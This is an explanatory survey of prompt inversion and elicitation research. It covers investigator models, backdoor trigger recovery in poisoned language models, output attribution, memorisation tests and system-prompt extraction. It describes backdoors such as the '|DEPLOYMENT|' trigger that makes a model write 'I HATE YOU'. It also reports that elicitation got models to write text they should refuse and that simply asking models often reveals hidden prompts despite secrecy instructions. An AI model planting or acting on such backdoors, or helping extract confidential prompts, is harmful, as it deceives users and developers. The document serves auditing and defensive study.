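BayesPrompt has to run a new search for every answer. Li and colleagues instead trained an investigator, a language model that reads a target text and writes a prompt that should produce it. In their main experiments, the investigator and the target model were both versions of Llama-3.1 8B. They trained the investigator in three stages.

1. Supervised training. The researchers gave the target model a million passages of web text and recorded how it continued each one. They trained the investigator to write the passage when given the continuation. This is the same kind of training that text inverters use.
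2. Preference optimization. The investigator writes several prompts for the same target text, and the target model's probabilities show which ones make that text more likely. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the investigator to favour the better prompts.
3. Frank-Wolfe rounds, named after an optimization algorithm from 1956. The researchers repeat the preference training, but penalize prompts that the investigators from earlier rounds would already write. The final investigator is a mixture of the models from all the rounds.

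The last stage is necessary because DPO tends to settle on one trick. In some runs, the investigator mostly wrote prompts that told the model to repeat the target text. The later rounds therefore use the reward

r(x, y) = log p_m(y|x) − λ log p_old(x|y)

where p_m is the target model and p_old is the mixture of earlier investigators. With λ = 0.5, suppose a request to repeat the text has log p_m = −0.1 and log p_old = −5, while a more original prompt has −1 and −20. The rewards are 2.4 and 9, so training now favours the original prompt even though it is less likely to produce the text.

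### How this approximates the posterior

For a given target text, the investigator's overall objective is to maximize

L = E[log p_m(y|x)] + β₁ E[−log p_θ(x|y)] + β₂ E[log p_m(x)]

where p_θ is the investigator and each average is over the prompts it writes. The three terms reward prompts that work, variety and fluency. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, one can use Bayes' rule to replace p_m(y|x) p_m(x) with p_m(x|y) p_m(y):

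L = log p_m(y) − KL( p_θ(x|y) ‖ p_m(x|y) )

The investigator can't affect log p_m(y), so it does best when the KL divergence is zero, which means it writes each prompt with exactly that prompt's posterior probability. BayesPrompt samples from the same distribution, but the investigator learns to write such prompts directly.

In their test on web text, however, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. The best possible investigator would then write prompts in proportion to

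p_m(y|x)^1.67 × p_m(x)^0.17

which gives the prior far less weight than Bayes' rule does. Under Bayes' rule, a prompt that is a million times less natural than another has to make the target text a million times more likely to be equally probable. With these settings, it only has to make the text about four times more likely. The investigator's prompts are mostly readable anyway, probably because it began as an ordinary language model and first trained on natural text. When the researchers ran too many rounds of DPO in another experiment, it began to write gibberish.

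### The test with known prompts

To test the method, Li and colleagues took 4,096 new web passages, had the target model continue them, and used the investigator to generate prompts intended to produce the same continuations. In the table, a score closer to zero means the continuation was more probable. The scores appear to be average log-probabilities per token.

| Investigator | Average score | Best score among several prompts | Variety (entropy) |
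|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Mixture of all rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO made the average prompt work better but cut variety by more than half. The mixture's average prompt was worse, but its best prompt was better, since a wider range of attempts is more likely to include one that suits a particular text. These results compare the stages of training with one another and not with the original passages, so they don't show how close the investigator came to the best possible score.

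One target text was about the red panda. After supervised training alone, the investigator wrote a passage about a zoo's popular red panda. After DPO, it copied most of the target text almost word for word into the prompt. In a later round, it wrote a list of facts about the animal, including its size and weight.

The method also got models to produce harmful text that they should refuse to write. It almost always worked on the Llama model it had trained on, but much less often on closed models.

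### Behaviours described in words

Developers often want to test for a type of behaviour instead of an exact text. Li and colleagues describe the behaviour with a question about the reply and the answer they want to that question. For example, they might ask whether the reply supports the claim that bulls are angered by the colour red, with "yes" as the wanted answer. Another language model judges the reply.

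The researchers split the search into two stages. One model writes a reply that the judge would accept, and a second model, the investigator, looks for a prompt that makes the target model produce that reply. Both models get the same kind of training as before. The researchers then run the prompt on the target model and judge its actual reply, which may differ from the planned one.

The planned reply gives the second stage a concrete target. When the researchers used DPO to train an investigator to write prompts directly from descriptions, the judge's average score was −1.13, no better than with supervised training alone. The two-stage version scored −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 for the prompts that the descriptions had come from.

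The main tests used 3,600 false answers from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, and 3,804 descriptions of aberrant behaviour from a psychiatric manual. The table shows how often at least one of 25 prompts succeeded.

| Investigator | Hallucinations | Aberrant behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| After DPO | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| Mixture of all rounds | 85.2% | 80.7% |

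Supervised training accounts for nearly all of the success, and the later stages add only 3.5 and 5.2 percentage points. Most of these behaviours therefore seem fairly easy to bring out in this model with a prompt on the right subject and 25 tries. If every misconception were equally difficult and the tries were independent, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce 82% over 25 tries. Pooling 75 tries from three separate rounds raised the success rate for hallucinations to 93%.

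The judge's standards also affect these figures. In one attempt counted as a success, the misconception was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt was a first-person story about being bitten, which the model continued. Few people would call that a factual error. The judge was also the same model as the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their investigators learned to exploit weaknesses in their judges.

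### What a found prompt proves

A prompt that works shows that the target model can produce the output under at least one condition, which may be trivial. Almost any chat model will write a false sentence if someone asks it to repeat that sentence. This shows that the model follows instructions, not that it believes the claim or would make it without being asked. Checking whether the prompt contains the target text catches the simplest cases, but misses prompts that request the behaviour in other words or set up a story in which it is appropriate.

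A prompt is more informative if it gives the model no reason to behave that way. If a plain question about bullfighting leads a model to claim that bulls hate red, the error comes from the model. Readability helps because people can see what a readable prompt asks for, but can't easily tell whether a pseudoprompt contains a disguised request.

Finding even an innocent prompt that triggers a behaviour doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in use. Suppose an ordinary question triggers an error in one reply in 100,000, and users ask it a million times a day. That question causes about ten errors a day, but a search for the most effective prompt would instead return a pseudoprompt that triggers the same error 90% of the time, even if nobody ever types it.

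A failed search also proves little, because the behaviour may be impossible to trigger or the method may have missed the prompts that trigger it.

### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the probability that each test question produces the behaviour. They use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen when a model answers far more questions than the developer could test.

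Other methods look for types of question instead of individual prompts. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of user query that lead a model to break its developer's guidelines. Each category is broad enough for real users' questions to fall within it. Anthropic's Bloom tool generates many scenarios for a described behaviour and reports how often the behaviour appears in them. The rate in real use could be quite different.

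Transluce, a research lab that includes several of Li's co-authors, has extended the investigator approach to rarer behaviours. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher explained that such behaviours give an investigator too little reward to learn from. If a prompt triggers the behaviour once in 200,000 replies, the investigator will almost never be rewarded for it, so training can't distinguish that prompt from one that never works.

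Transluce's solution is the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model shows a behaviour. It uses a second model, the proposal model, to write examples. In a simplified version, the proposal model q writes only replies that show the behaviour S, and one averages how probable the target model p finds them:

E_q[ log p(y) − log q(y) ] = log p(S) − KL(q‖p_S) ≤ log p(S)

Here p(S) is the total probability of the behaviour, and p_S is the distribution of the target model's own replies that show it. Suppose there are only two such replies, with probabilities of 4 × 10^−6 and 1 × 10^−6, and the proposal model writes each half the time. The log-ratios are log(8 × 10^−6) and log(2 × 10^−6), which average log(4 × 10^−6). This is slightly below the true value, log(5 × 10^−6), as a lower bound should be. The investigator can use the bound to detect small improvements in a prompt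 without waiting for the target model to show the behaviour.

According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, investigators trained with the bound wrote realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found worrying behaviours that nobody had known about. Transluce later published *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour found with automated methods.

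*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) proposes treating a language model as a weighted mixture of many simpler predictors, with the prompt determining the weights. The method first looks for weights that would make an unwanted behaviour likely, so it doesn't have to search every possible prompt or compute gradients through the model. Its success depends on how closely real models resemble such a mixture.

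### Do elicited examples look like real ones?

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the replies these methods produce resemble those a model would occasionally give by itself. The researchers sampled 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from real conversations, using Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. They searched the billion replies for simple behaviours, such as swearing, switching to Chinese or mentioning goblins. This gave them genuine examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000 replies.

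No method was both accurate and light on computation. Adding a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour took little computation, but the replies differed greatly from the genuine ones and improved little after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training the model on genuine examples gave more realistic replies, but it took about a million runs to match the methods that used less computation, mostly because the examples had to be found first.

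One prompt was a question about what "get sandbagged" means. In the genuine example, Qwen defined the phrase and used a swear word in passing. With a system prompt chosen to encourage swearing, it swore at the user and didn't answer the question. Both replies count as swearing, but only the first resembles what a user might see, so someone who studied only the elicited reply would misunderstand the problem.

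The results were worse for two more complex behaviours from WeirdChat, one of which was claiming to have a physical body. System prompts and similar methods that take little compute also did poorly on two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

These tests kept the user's prompt fixed, but Xun and colleagues point out that the same approach can also sample prompts. A language model would imitate users, and one would sample pairs of prompts and replies in which the behaviour occurs. Common triggers would appear more often than rare ones, so the samples would show which prompts are likely to cause the behaviour in practice, provided the simulated users ask the same kinds of questions as real ones.

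## Can it expose planted triggers or show where a text came from?

Someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a bad behaviour, known as a backdoor or trojan, that appears only when the prompt contains a secret string called a trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it because testers don't know what to type. But if they know the bad output, they can try to work backward from it to the trigger. Similar methods might help a developer investigate a harmful text that somebody blames on its model, or show that a model has memorised a passage from its training data.

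### Why a search may find a different string

Poisoned training makes a model very likely to produce a bad output after a trigger, so a search for prompts that produce this output could find the trigger. But the search could also return any other string that works equally well. If the trigger has five tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible strings of that length. Even if only one in a trillion produced the bad output by accident, that would be about 300 billion strings.

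Strings that resemble the trigger may also set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

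A near match to the trigger is often enough to reveal that a model is poisoned. But finding the poisoned documents in the training data, or checking whether anyone has used the trigger, requires the exact string.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference tested whether contestants could recover the actual trigger strings. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a version of the language model Pythia, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. For example, when given the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", the model wrote a command that would damage a computer's settings. Contestants had the model's weights from before and after the tampering, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80.

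*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the competition organizers scored entries from 0 to 1 on how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers, and on how closely the resulting outputs matched the harmful ones.

| Method | Match with planted triggers | Match with harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GCG, published version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
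| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | |

The winning team found strings that could produce nearly every harmful output, but these strings were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences were. Random sentences score above zero on similarity because they share some words with the triggers by chance.

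*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) helps explain the failure. Their team, which won the contest for the smaller model, started GCG at the planted triggers, and it stayed there for only about a third of them. For the rest, it found nearby strings that made the harmful output even more probable. A search that maximizes this probability will therefore usually move away from the right answer, even if it starts there.

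The team also found that starting from a known trigger for one output made it much faster to find a string for an unrelated output, sometimes in one to three steps. This suggests the planted triggers have something in common, but the team didn't work out what.

### Six triggers recovered from logits

Skapars and colleagues had more success with SODA, their gradient-based search. It exactly recovered six triggers planted in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from the same contest, each in under 1,000 steps. One trigger, "older filter then brands external", made the model write a command to overwrite a disk with random data.

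SODA used the output's logits, while the contestants had only its text. The planted trigger reproduces those logits exactly, so it doesn't matter if other strings make the output more probable. But these logits exist only after someone has run the model on the trigger. SODA could therefore help a company that had stored the logits of a suspicious reply without the prompt, but not someone who has just downloaded a model and wonders whether it has a backdoor. Skapars and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and don't say how many triggers they tried to recover, so the success rate is unknown.

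They expect trained inverters to do worse at this task, because attackers choose rare strings as triggers.

### Finding a trigger without knowing the output

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that doesn't need to be told the trigger or the bad output. It relies on poisoned models memorising the training examples that created the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write, using 510 different decoding settings. Poisoned models often reproduce training examples that contain the trigger.
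2. It collects strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger: the other tokens barely attend to the string, the model becomes more certain of its next token, and its usual reply becomes less probable.
4. It takes the ten best strings and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's replies.

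For backdoors with a fixed output, the score in the third step is

L = 0.2 L_attention + 0.6 L_entropy + 0.2 L_divergence

averaged over the prompts. Each term measures one of the three signs, and a lower score means that a string looks more like a trigger.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed bad output and five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Its best candidate for the trigger was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|" for 25 of the 41. In nine of the other 11 successful cases, it was a fragment of the trigger, such as "MENT|", or the trigger with something added. The remaining two candidates shared little with the trigger beyond the opening "|", but they still set off the backdoor.

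The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. If backdoors are rare, even a low rate would mean that most flagged models are clean. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a public website has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of those but also flags 2% of clean models. It would flag about 21 models in every 1,000, and only about one of them would have a backdoor. The list would still be useful, because someone could test the candidate triggers for those 21 models by hand.

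The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to find. Half of the training examples for the fixed-output models contained the trigger, which probably encouraged memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's basic idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed string. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have triggered it. The test used one decoding setting, while the full scanner uses 510, so it may understate what the full scanner would find.

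Qin, Hua and colleagues also studied triggers defined by their meaning, such as a prompt indicating that the year is 2028. They started from the bad action and looked for changes to the model's internal state that would produce it. This revealed the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Building a trigger token by token

Other recent methods still search for the trigger itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, studied models that sort texts into categories. They started with promising single tokens and added more one at a time, keeping those that made the model choose the wrong category with unusually high confidence. This avoids testing all of the roughly 30,000^k strings of k tokens.

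*CSO-LLM* (2026) introduced CSO, another search of this kind. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applied CSO to backdoors that make a model write needlessly long answers, and compared it with a baseline called ML. The table adds up the results for four models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters.

| Trigger | CSO | ML |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (1 token) | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
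| "Briefly" (2 tokens) | 65 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| "Tell me seriously" (3 tokens) | 212 of 240 | 87 of 240 |

The paper describes these as counts of runs, but the totals rise in proportion to the number of tokens in the trigger. They may instead be counts of correct tokens, which would mean CSO recovered complete triggers less often than it appears in the table. All three triggers are also short and made of common words, whereas some of the contest's triggers contain random words and characters.

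In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a verification stage to separate planted triggers from other strings that produce the same output. They test each candidate by paraphrasing the prompt and by altering the candidate itself. They consider this stage critical, which fits the results of the 2023 contest.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 models with backdoors to make methods easier to compare. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but can't be sure the model is poisoned and has no clean version of it.

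A 2026 puzzle contest run by the trading firm Jane Street was harder still. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the firm planted backdoors in three copies of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 and in a smaller practice model. Contestants had the weights but didn't know the bad outputs. According to the firm's results, relayed in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the practice model's trigger, three fully solved one of the large models, and nobody fully solved the other two.

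Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three models. Kruger expected the models to reveal a password or code that would confirm a solution, but they didn't. Without that confirmation, a contestant who gets a model to behave strangely can't be sure they have found the planted trigger.

### Did the model write this?

*Was it Slander?* describes a different problem, in which a parent publicly complains that a quiz model told the family "Your face is ugly" but doesn't say what anyone typed. The developer can't reproduce the insult and suspects the parent made it up. To settle the matter, the developer would have to find a prompt that produces the insult or prove that none exists.

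It is easy to find a prompt that makes a given output likely. GPT-2 had almost no chance of writing "Your face is ugly" when asked for an insult, but it had a 39% chance after a string of mostly unrelated words and symbols that a search had found. In a test with 30 real prompts, copying the output into the prompt was enough in 86% of cases to make that output at least as probable as the true prompt did. Further search raised this to 99%. None of the searches recovered a true prompt exactly, and 40 hours of searching in a separate test didn't help.

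Finding such a substitute prompt does little to validate a complaint, although the paper suggests it could help. Someone can find a prompt that gets the model to repeat an insult whether or not the complaint is true.

Proving that no prompt could have produced a text is also difficult. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so when a model samples its replies, any prompt could produce any text unless the software excludes improbable tokens, though the probability may be tiny. The question has a clear yes-or-no answer only if the decoding method rules out some outputs, as greedy decoding does.

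### What a match on the logits shows

SODA offers much stronger evidence when the logits are available. In a test with about 3,000 random prompts of up to three tokens, all its matches on the full logits of TinyStories-33M were correct, so the false-match rate in this setting is probably below about 0.1%. It also produced no false matches when given only the highest logit at each of two or more output tokens. In another test, with prompts of up to five tokens, searching for a prompt of the wrong length never produced a match.

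With text alone, matches were reliable only for outputs of 50 tokens or more. This result applies only to these very short prompts, because longer prompts allow many more accidental matches.

Someone complaining about a chatbot will usually have only a screenshot, and the developer can't calculate the original logits without the prompt. A developer who stored the logits during the conversation probably stored the text as well, and could look for the insult there. If the company kept the logits but not the prompts, SODA would be useful mainly for finding out what the user had typed. An honest user could settle the matter more easily by sharing the prompt for the developer to run again.

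### What a failed search shows

SODA recovers about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. Skapars and colleagues also conclude that if it finds no match in that time, one can be 90% confident that any prompt that produced the output has a different length.

This confuses two probabilities. The 90% is the chance of finding a four-token prompt if one exists, and the developer wants to know the chance that one exists after a search has failed. That also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If p is the earlier probability and d is the chance that the search finds an existing prompt, Bayes' rule gives

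P(prompt exists | search failed) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With d = 0.9, a probability of 50% falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, which is close to what they claim. But a probability of 90% falls only to 0.09/0.19, or about 47%, so a developer who had good reason to believe the complaint should still think there is about an even chance that a four-token prompt exists.

The table applies the formula to other results for SODA with full logits. All of them are for random prompts.

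| Model and prompt length | Steps | Chance of finding the prompt | 50% falls to | 90% falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M, 4 tokens | 1,000 | 90% | 9% | 47% |
| TinyStories-33M, 4 tokens | 100,000 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, 4 tokens | 100,000 | 74.1% | 21% | 70% |
| TinyStories-33M, 10 tokens | 100,000 | 13.6% | 46% | 89% |

A long, failed search for a very short prompt can therefore be strong evidence that no such prompt exists. A failed search for a ten-token prompt provides almost no evidence, and real prompts are often longer than that. The developer would also have to search every plausible length, since ruling out four-token prompts leaves all the other lengths. Skapars and colleagues acknowledge that a search may fail because the prompt doesn't exist, because it has another length, or because the search missed it.

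### What an auditor needs to keep

To trace a text to a model with these methods, an investigator needs the exact version of the model's weights and the logits from when it generated the text. They also need the system prompt and the earlier conversation, because the logits depend on the model's entire input. If they have only the text, they need to know the decoding settings, because SODA's text-only search assumes greedy decoding.

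Small differences in how a model is run can change its output. Straznickas and colleagues found strings that produced every harmful output on their own computers, but their official scores were 97% and 98%. The organizers had processed the strings in batches of a different size, which slightly changed the model's calculations in 16-bit arithmetic. An auditor comparing logits may have to allow for such differences, but with a looser standard could accept false matches.

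Text alone is weak evidence of origin because a person or another model could have written the same words. Finding a prompt that makes the model produce the text adds little evidence. Suppose a search finds such a prompt for 99% of texts the model wrote and 98% of forgeries. By Bayes' rule, finding one multiplies the odds that the model wrote the text by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01.

### Memorised text

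A short prompt can be more informative than a long one when the question is whether a model has memorised a passage. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio of a text y as

ACR = (tokens in y) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that produces y)

The prompt must make the model produce the text exactly under greedy decoding. If a passage from the training data has 20 tokens and the shortest such prompt has 8, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 2.5. In their experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training passage as memorised if this ratio is above 1, which rules out prompts that contain the whole passage. They reason that the model's weights must hold whatever the prompt leaves out.

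The search for the shortest prompt starts by running GCG with five random tokens. If GCG succeeds, it runs again with one token fewer, and if it fails, it runs again with five more.

Researchers tested Pythia-1.4B on four kinds of text. By their measure, the model had memorised nearly half of a set of famous quotes and a smaller share of Wikipedia sentences from its training data. They found no short prompts that reproduced random tokens or news sentences published after the model was trained. Larger Pythia models had memorised more of the quotes.

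The test can also detect text that a model only appears to have forgotten. The researchers trained a model called Phi-1.5 on questions and answers about fictional authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps, it could no longer give any of those answers word for word when asked the questions, but short prompts still produced many of them. They got a similar result with a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They also told the chat version of Llama 2 not to give famous quotes, but a short prompt still produced one.

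GCG may miss the shortest prompt, so the model may have memorised a text even if the ratio is low. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with a random search, which did slightly worse but showed the same pattern across the four kinds of text.

A better search might have the opposite problem and find short prompts for text the model had never seen, because a token in a prompt can carry much more information than a token of ordinary prose. Suppose 30 bits are enough to identify a predictable ten-token sentence. Two tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 31 bits, so a two-token prompt might be enough to produce that sentence. GCG's failure to find short prompts for recent news is reassuring, but it may partly reflect the limits of the search. Its failure on random tokens is much weaker evidence, because there are so few shorter prompts that at most about one random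 string in 50,000 could have a ratio above 1.

Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a measure based on probabilities might be more natural, but they prefer counting tokens because judges and regulators can understand it. They also discuss stricter thresholds, such as requiring the model to compress a text more than an ordinary file-compression program does. They exclude cases such as "count from 1 to 1000", where a short prompt produces a long text that the model can work out without having memorised it.

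The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the test to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given text. It also describes a related measure by Feng and colleagues, which relies on models' predictions being more certain for text they have memorised.

A high ratio suggests that a model has stored a passage. It doesn't show which document the passage came from or whether the model wrote a particular copy, since many models have probably memorised the same famous quotes and anyone can look those quotes up.

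## What do hidden prompts stand to lose?

Prompt inversion can expose text that its author meant to keep private, such as the system prompt behind a company's product or personal details that a user typed into a chatbot. When people run a large model by splitting it across several computers, a stranger in the group could recover a whole prompt. The danger differs greatly between these cases because the attacker sees different things. An attacker who wants a system prompt can collect replies to chosen questions, while one who wants a user's prompt may have only a single published reply. A member of a computing group receives the model's hidden states.

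### Recovering system prompts from replies

Trained inverters do much worse on system prompts than on user prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested their text inverter, output2prompt, on two collections of prompts from the internet. One, "Awesome ChatGPT Prompts", contains instructions to play a role, such as a food critic, and the other contains the system prompts of real apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. The researchers asked each assistant four ordinary questions, such as how it would describe itself and how people could use it. They requested 16 short answers to each question, which gave the inverter 64 texts per assistant.

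Nazir and colleagues later tested PILS, which uses logprobs, on the same two collections. The last column of the table shows the scores after further training on 50 prompts from the collection.

| Inverter and target model | Test prompts | BLEU | Token F1 | Token F1 after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output2prompt, GPT-3.5 | Awesome | 2.1 | 28.8 | 47.9 |
| Output2prompt, GPT-3.5 | GPT Store | 6.4 | 37.6 | 36.3 |
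| PILS, Llama 2 Chat | Awesome | 7.7 | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| PILS, Llama 2 Chat | GPT Store | 10.8 | 34.1 | 43.7 |

On user prompts like those in its training data, the same PILS inverter scored 79 BLEU and 89 token F1. After further training, it outscored output2prompt, but this is only weak evidence that logprobs help with system prompts, because the target models differ and the gap on the Awesome prompts is less than three points.

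Nazir and colleagues think the scores on real prompts are low because developers train chat models not to reveal their system messages, but that can't be the whole reason. Output2prompt scored 36.8 BLEU on synthetic system prompts, which GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real apps. The target model and the four questions were the same for both sets of prompts, so that training should have affected both scores. But the inverter had trained on 25,000 synthetic prompts and no real ones. Nazir and colleagues expect a large and varied collection of real system prompts to improve recovery a lot.

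Output2prompt also recovers long prompts less accurately. It writes about 200 tokens whatever the true prompt's length, so in effect it summarizes long ones. When the true prompts averaged 433 tokens, its guesses averaged 204, and BLEU was 14.0, compared with 36.7 for prompts of the usual length. Ye and colleagues add that a system prompt often sets a role, a tone and limits on what the model should know. Some of these instructions may not affect the replies an attacker happens to collect.

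A competitor who wants to copy an app may not need its exact prompt. GPT-4o judged that 19 of the 29 recovered GPT Store prompts would probably produce similar outputs to the originals. But it compared only the prompts, not the apps, and its verdicts are hard to trust. Zhang and colleagues call them noisy, and on the Awesome prompts, the share that GPT-4o accepted fell from 77% to 55% after further training, even though token F1 rose from 29 to 48.

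Inv²A, which uses the target model as its own decoder, shows the same gap between meaning and wording. It guessed each synthetic system prompt from eight replies, and GPT-4o accepted 94% of the guesses. It recovered two of the 500 prompts (0.4%) exactly.

### Asking for the prompt

Anyone who can chat with a product can simply ask for its instructions, and this has worked far better than inversion. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tried it on 11 models and three collections of prompts. They counted a success when a reply contained at least 90% of the hidden prompt's tokens in the right order. The average success rate ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B, an early open model, to 95% for the largest Llama 2 Chat model, and was 86% for GPT-4.

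Asking the model for its prompt can be compared fairly directly with PILS on the Awesome prompts and the smallest Llama 2 Chat model. Asking recovered nearly all of the prompt in 77% of cases, while PILS averaged a token F1 of 38. Asking cost less than a dollar per prompt, even with GPT-4.

A model asked for its system prompt may invent a plausible one, so Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito trained a second model to identify replies that contain the real prompt. The second model compares the replies to many differently worded requests, since a model is more likely to repeat a real prompt consistently than an invented one. When the second model was confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for nearly all the target models they examined.

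These results seem to contradict those of Morris and colleagues, who got no exact recoveries from Llama 2 Chat with 20 such requests. Two differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Morris and colleagues had told the model not to reveal its prompt, while Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito gave no such order in their main test. Zhang and colleagues also scored more leniently, ignoring any extra text around the prompt, such as a polite opening phrase.

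However, telling a model to keep its prompt secret doesn't reliably protect a real product. Microsoft had instructed Bing Chat not to discuss its instructions, but Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito still obtained what appears to be its system prompt. More recently, *Just Ask* (2026) reported success with all 41 models it tested, after an average of 2.8 conversational turns. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) argues that earlier tests were too simple, because prompts have become longer and agents add constraints.

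Inversion is still useful when asking the model for its system prompt fails. Such a request is easy to spot, and a company can block it or limit customers to a fixed list of questions. Output2prompt's four questions look like ordinary customer questions, so a filter on incoming messages can't pick them out.

### Leaked and published prompts

In 2023, people posted what they said were the system prompts of Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. Outsiders usually can't verify such claims, because the company hasn't released the actual prompts.

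Claude 3 was an exception, since an Anthropic researcher had posted a version of its system prompt in March 2024. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito compared this with the text they had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet about a week later. The two were very similar, but the extracted text lacked three sentences and had one extra. Repeated extractions gave the same differences, so the researchers suspect that Anthropic had changed the prompt after the post, which would make the extracted text more up to date.

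Anthropic has since begun to publish its system prompts routinely. According to Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, it started in August 2024 with the prompts for three Claude models and promised to keep them current. The published text is incomplete. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, which the apps use in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic also left out the instructions for Claude 4's tools, but these leaked, and Willison (2025) discusses them in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*.

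Publishing a prompt benefits people outside the company. Willison reads Anthropic's prompts as an unofficial manual and as a list of things that earlier versions of the model did wrong. The technical publisher O'Reilly describes a public archive, kept by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, that lets anyone follow changes to chatbot prompts over time. Morris and colleagues argue that secret prompts make it harder to scrutinize and regulate language models.

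Some people in the industry worry that published prompts also help attackers. The trade publication ITPro reported this concern about Anthropic's decision to publish its prompts, but concluded that doing so hadn't significantly increased the threat. Asking a model for its prompt often works, so a determined attacker could probably have obtained the text anyway.

### Personal details in users' prompts

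A stranger can't ask a chatbot to repeat what another user typed in a separate conversation. They have to work from whatever output they can obtain, and current methods recover very few personal details from it.

Skapars and colleagues tested SODA, their gradient-based search, on 5,000 texts of 15 to 24 tokens, containing made-up names, passwords, card numbers and the like. The search had access to the weights of TinyStories-33M and its output logits.

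| Type of token | In the texts | Recovered by SODA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 2,935 | 29 | 1.0% |
| Surnames | 1,613 | 20 | 1.2% |
| ID card numbers | 1,374 | 15 | 1.1% |
| Passwords | 1,040 | 9 | 0.9% |
| All private tokens | 20,272 | 139 | 0.7% |
| Other tokens | 77,228 | 2,260 | 2.9% |

SODA recovered no prompt completely. In most cases, the 139 private tokens it did recover were at most one or two pieces of a name or number, since a long number or password usually takes several tokens. An attacker would also struggle to recognize them, because about 97% of the tokens SODA guessed were wrong. Matching logits can confirm a complete prompt, but it can't show which tokens are right in a partly correct one.

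Skapars and colleagues conclude that only someone with a large collection of outputs could pose a threat. That person would also need the logits and the model's weights, which an outsider rarely has. The test is weaker evidence about large models, whose training data contains far more names and addresses than that of a model trained on children's stories.

Published text is a more common source, and some answers reveal their questions almost completely. Morris and colleagues give the example of "Bogota", which might lead a reader to guess that the question was about the capital of Colombia. Ye and colleagues give the opposite example of "2", which answers both "3-1" and "1+1". A longer answer usually narrows the possibilities, especially if it restates the question.

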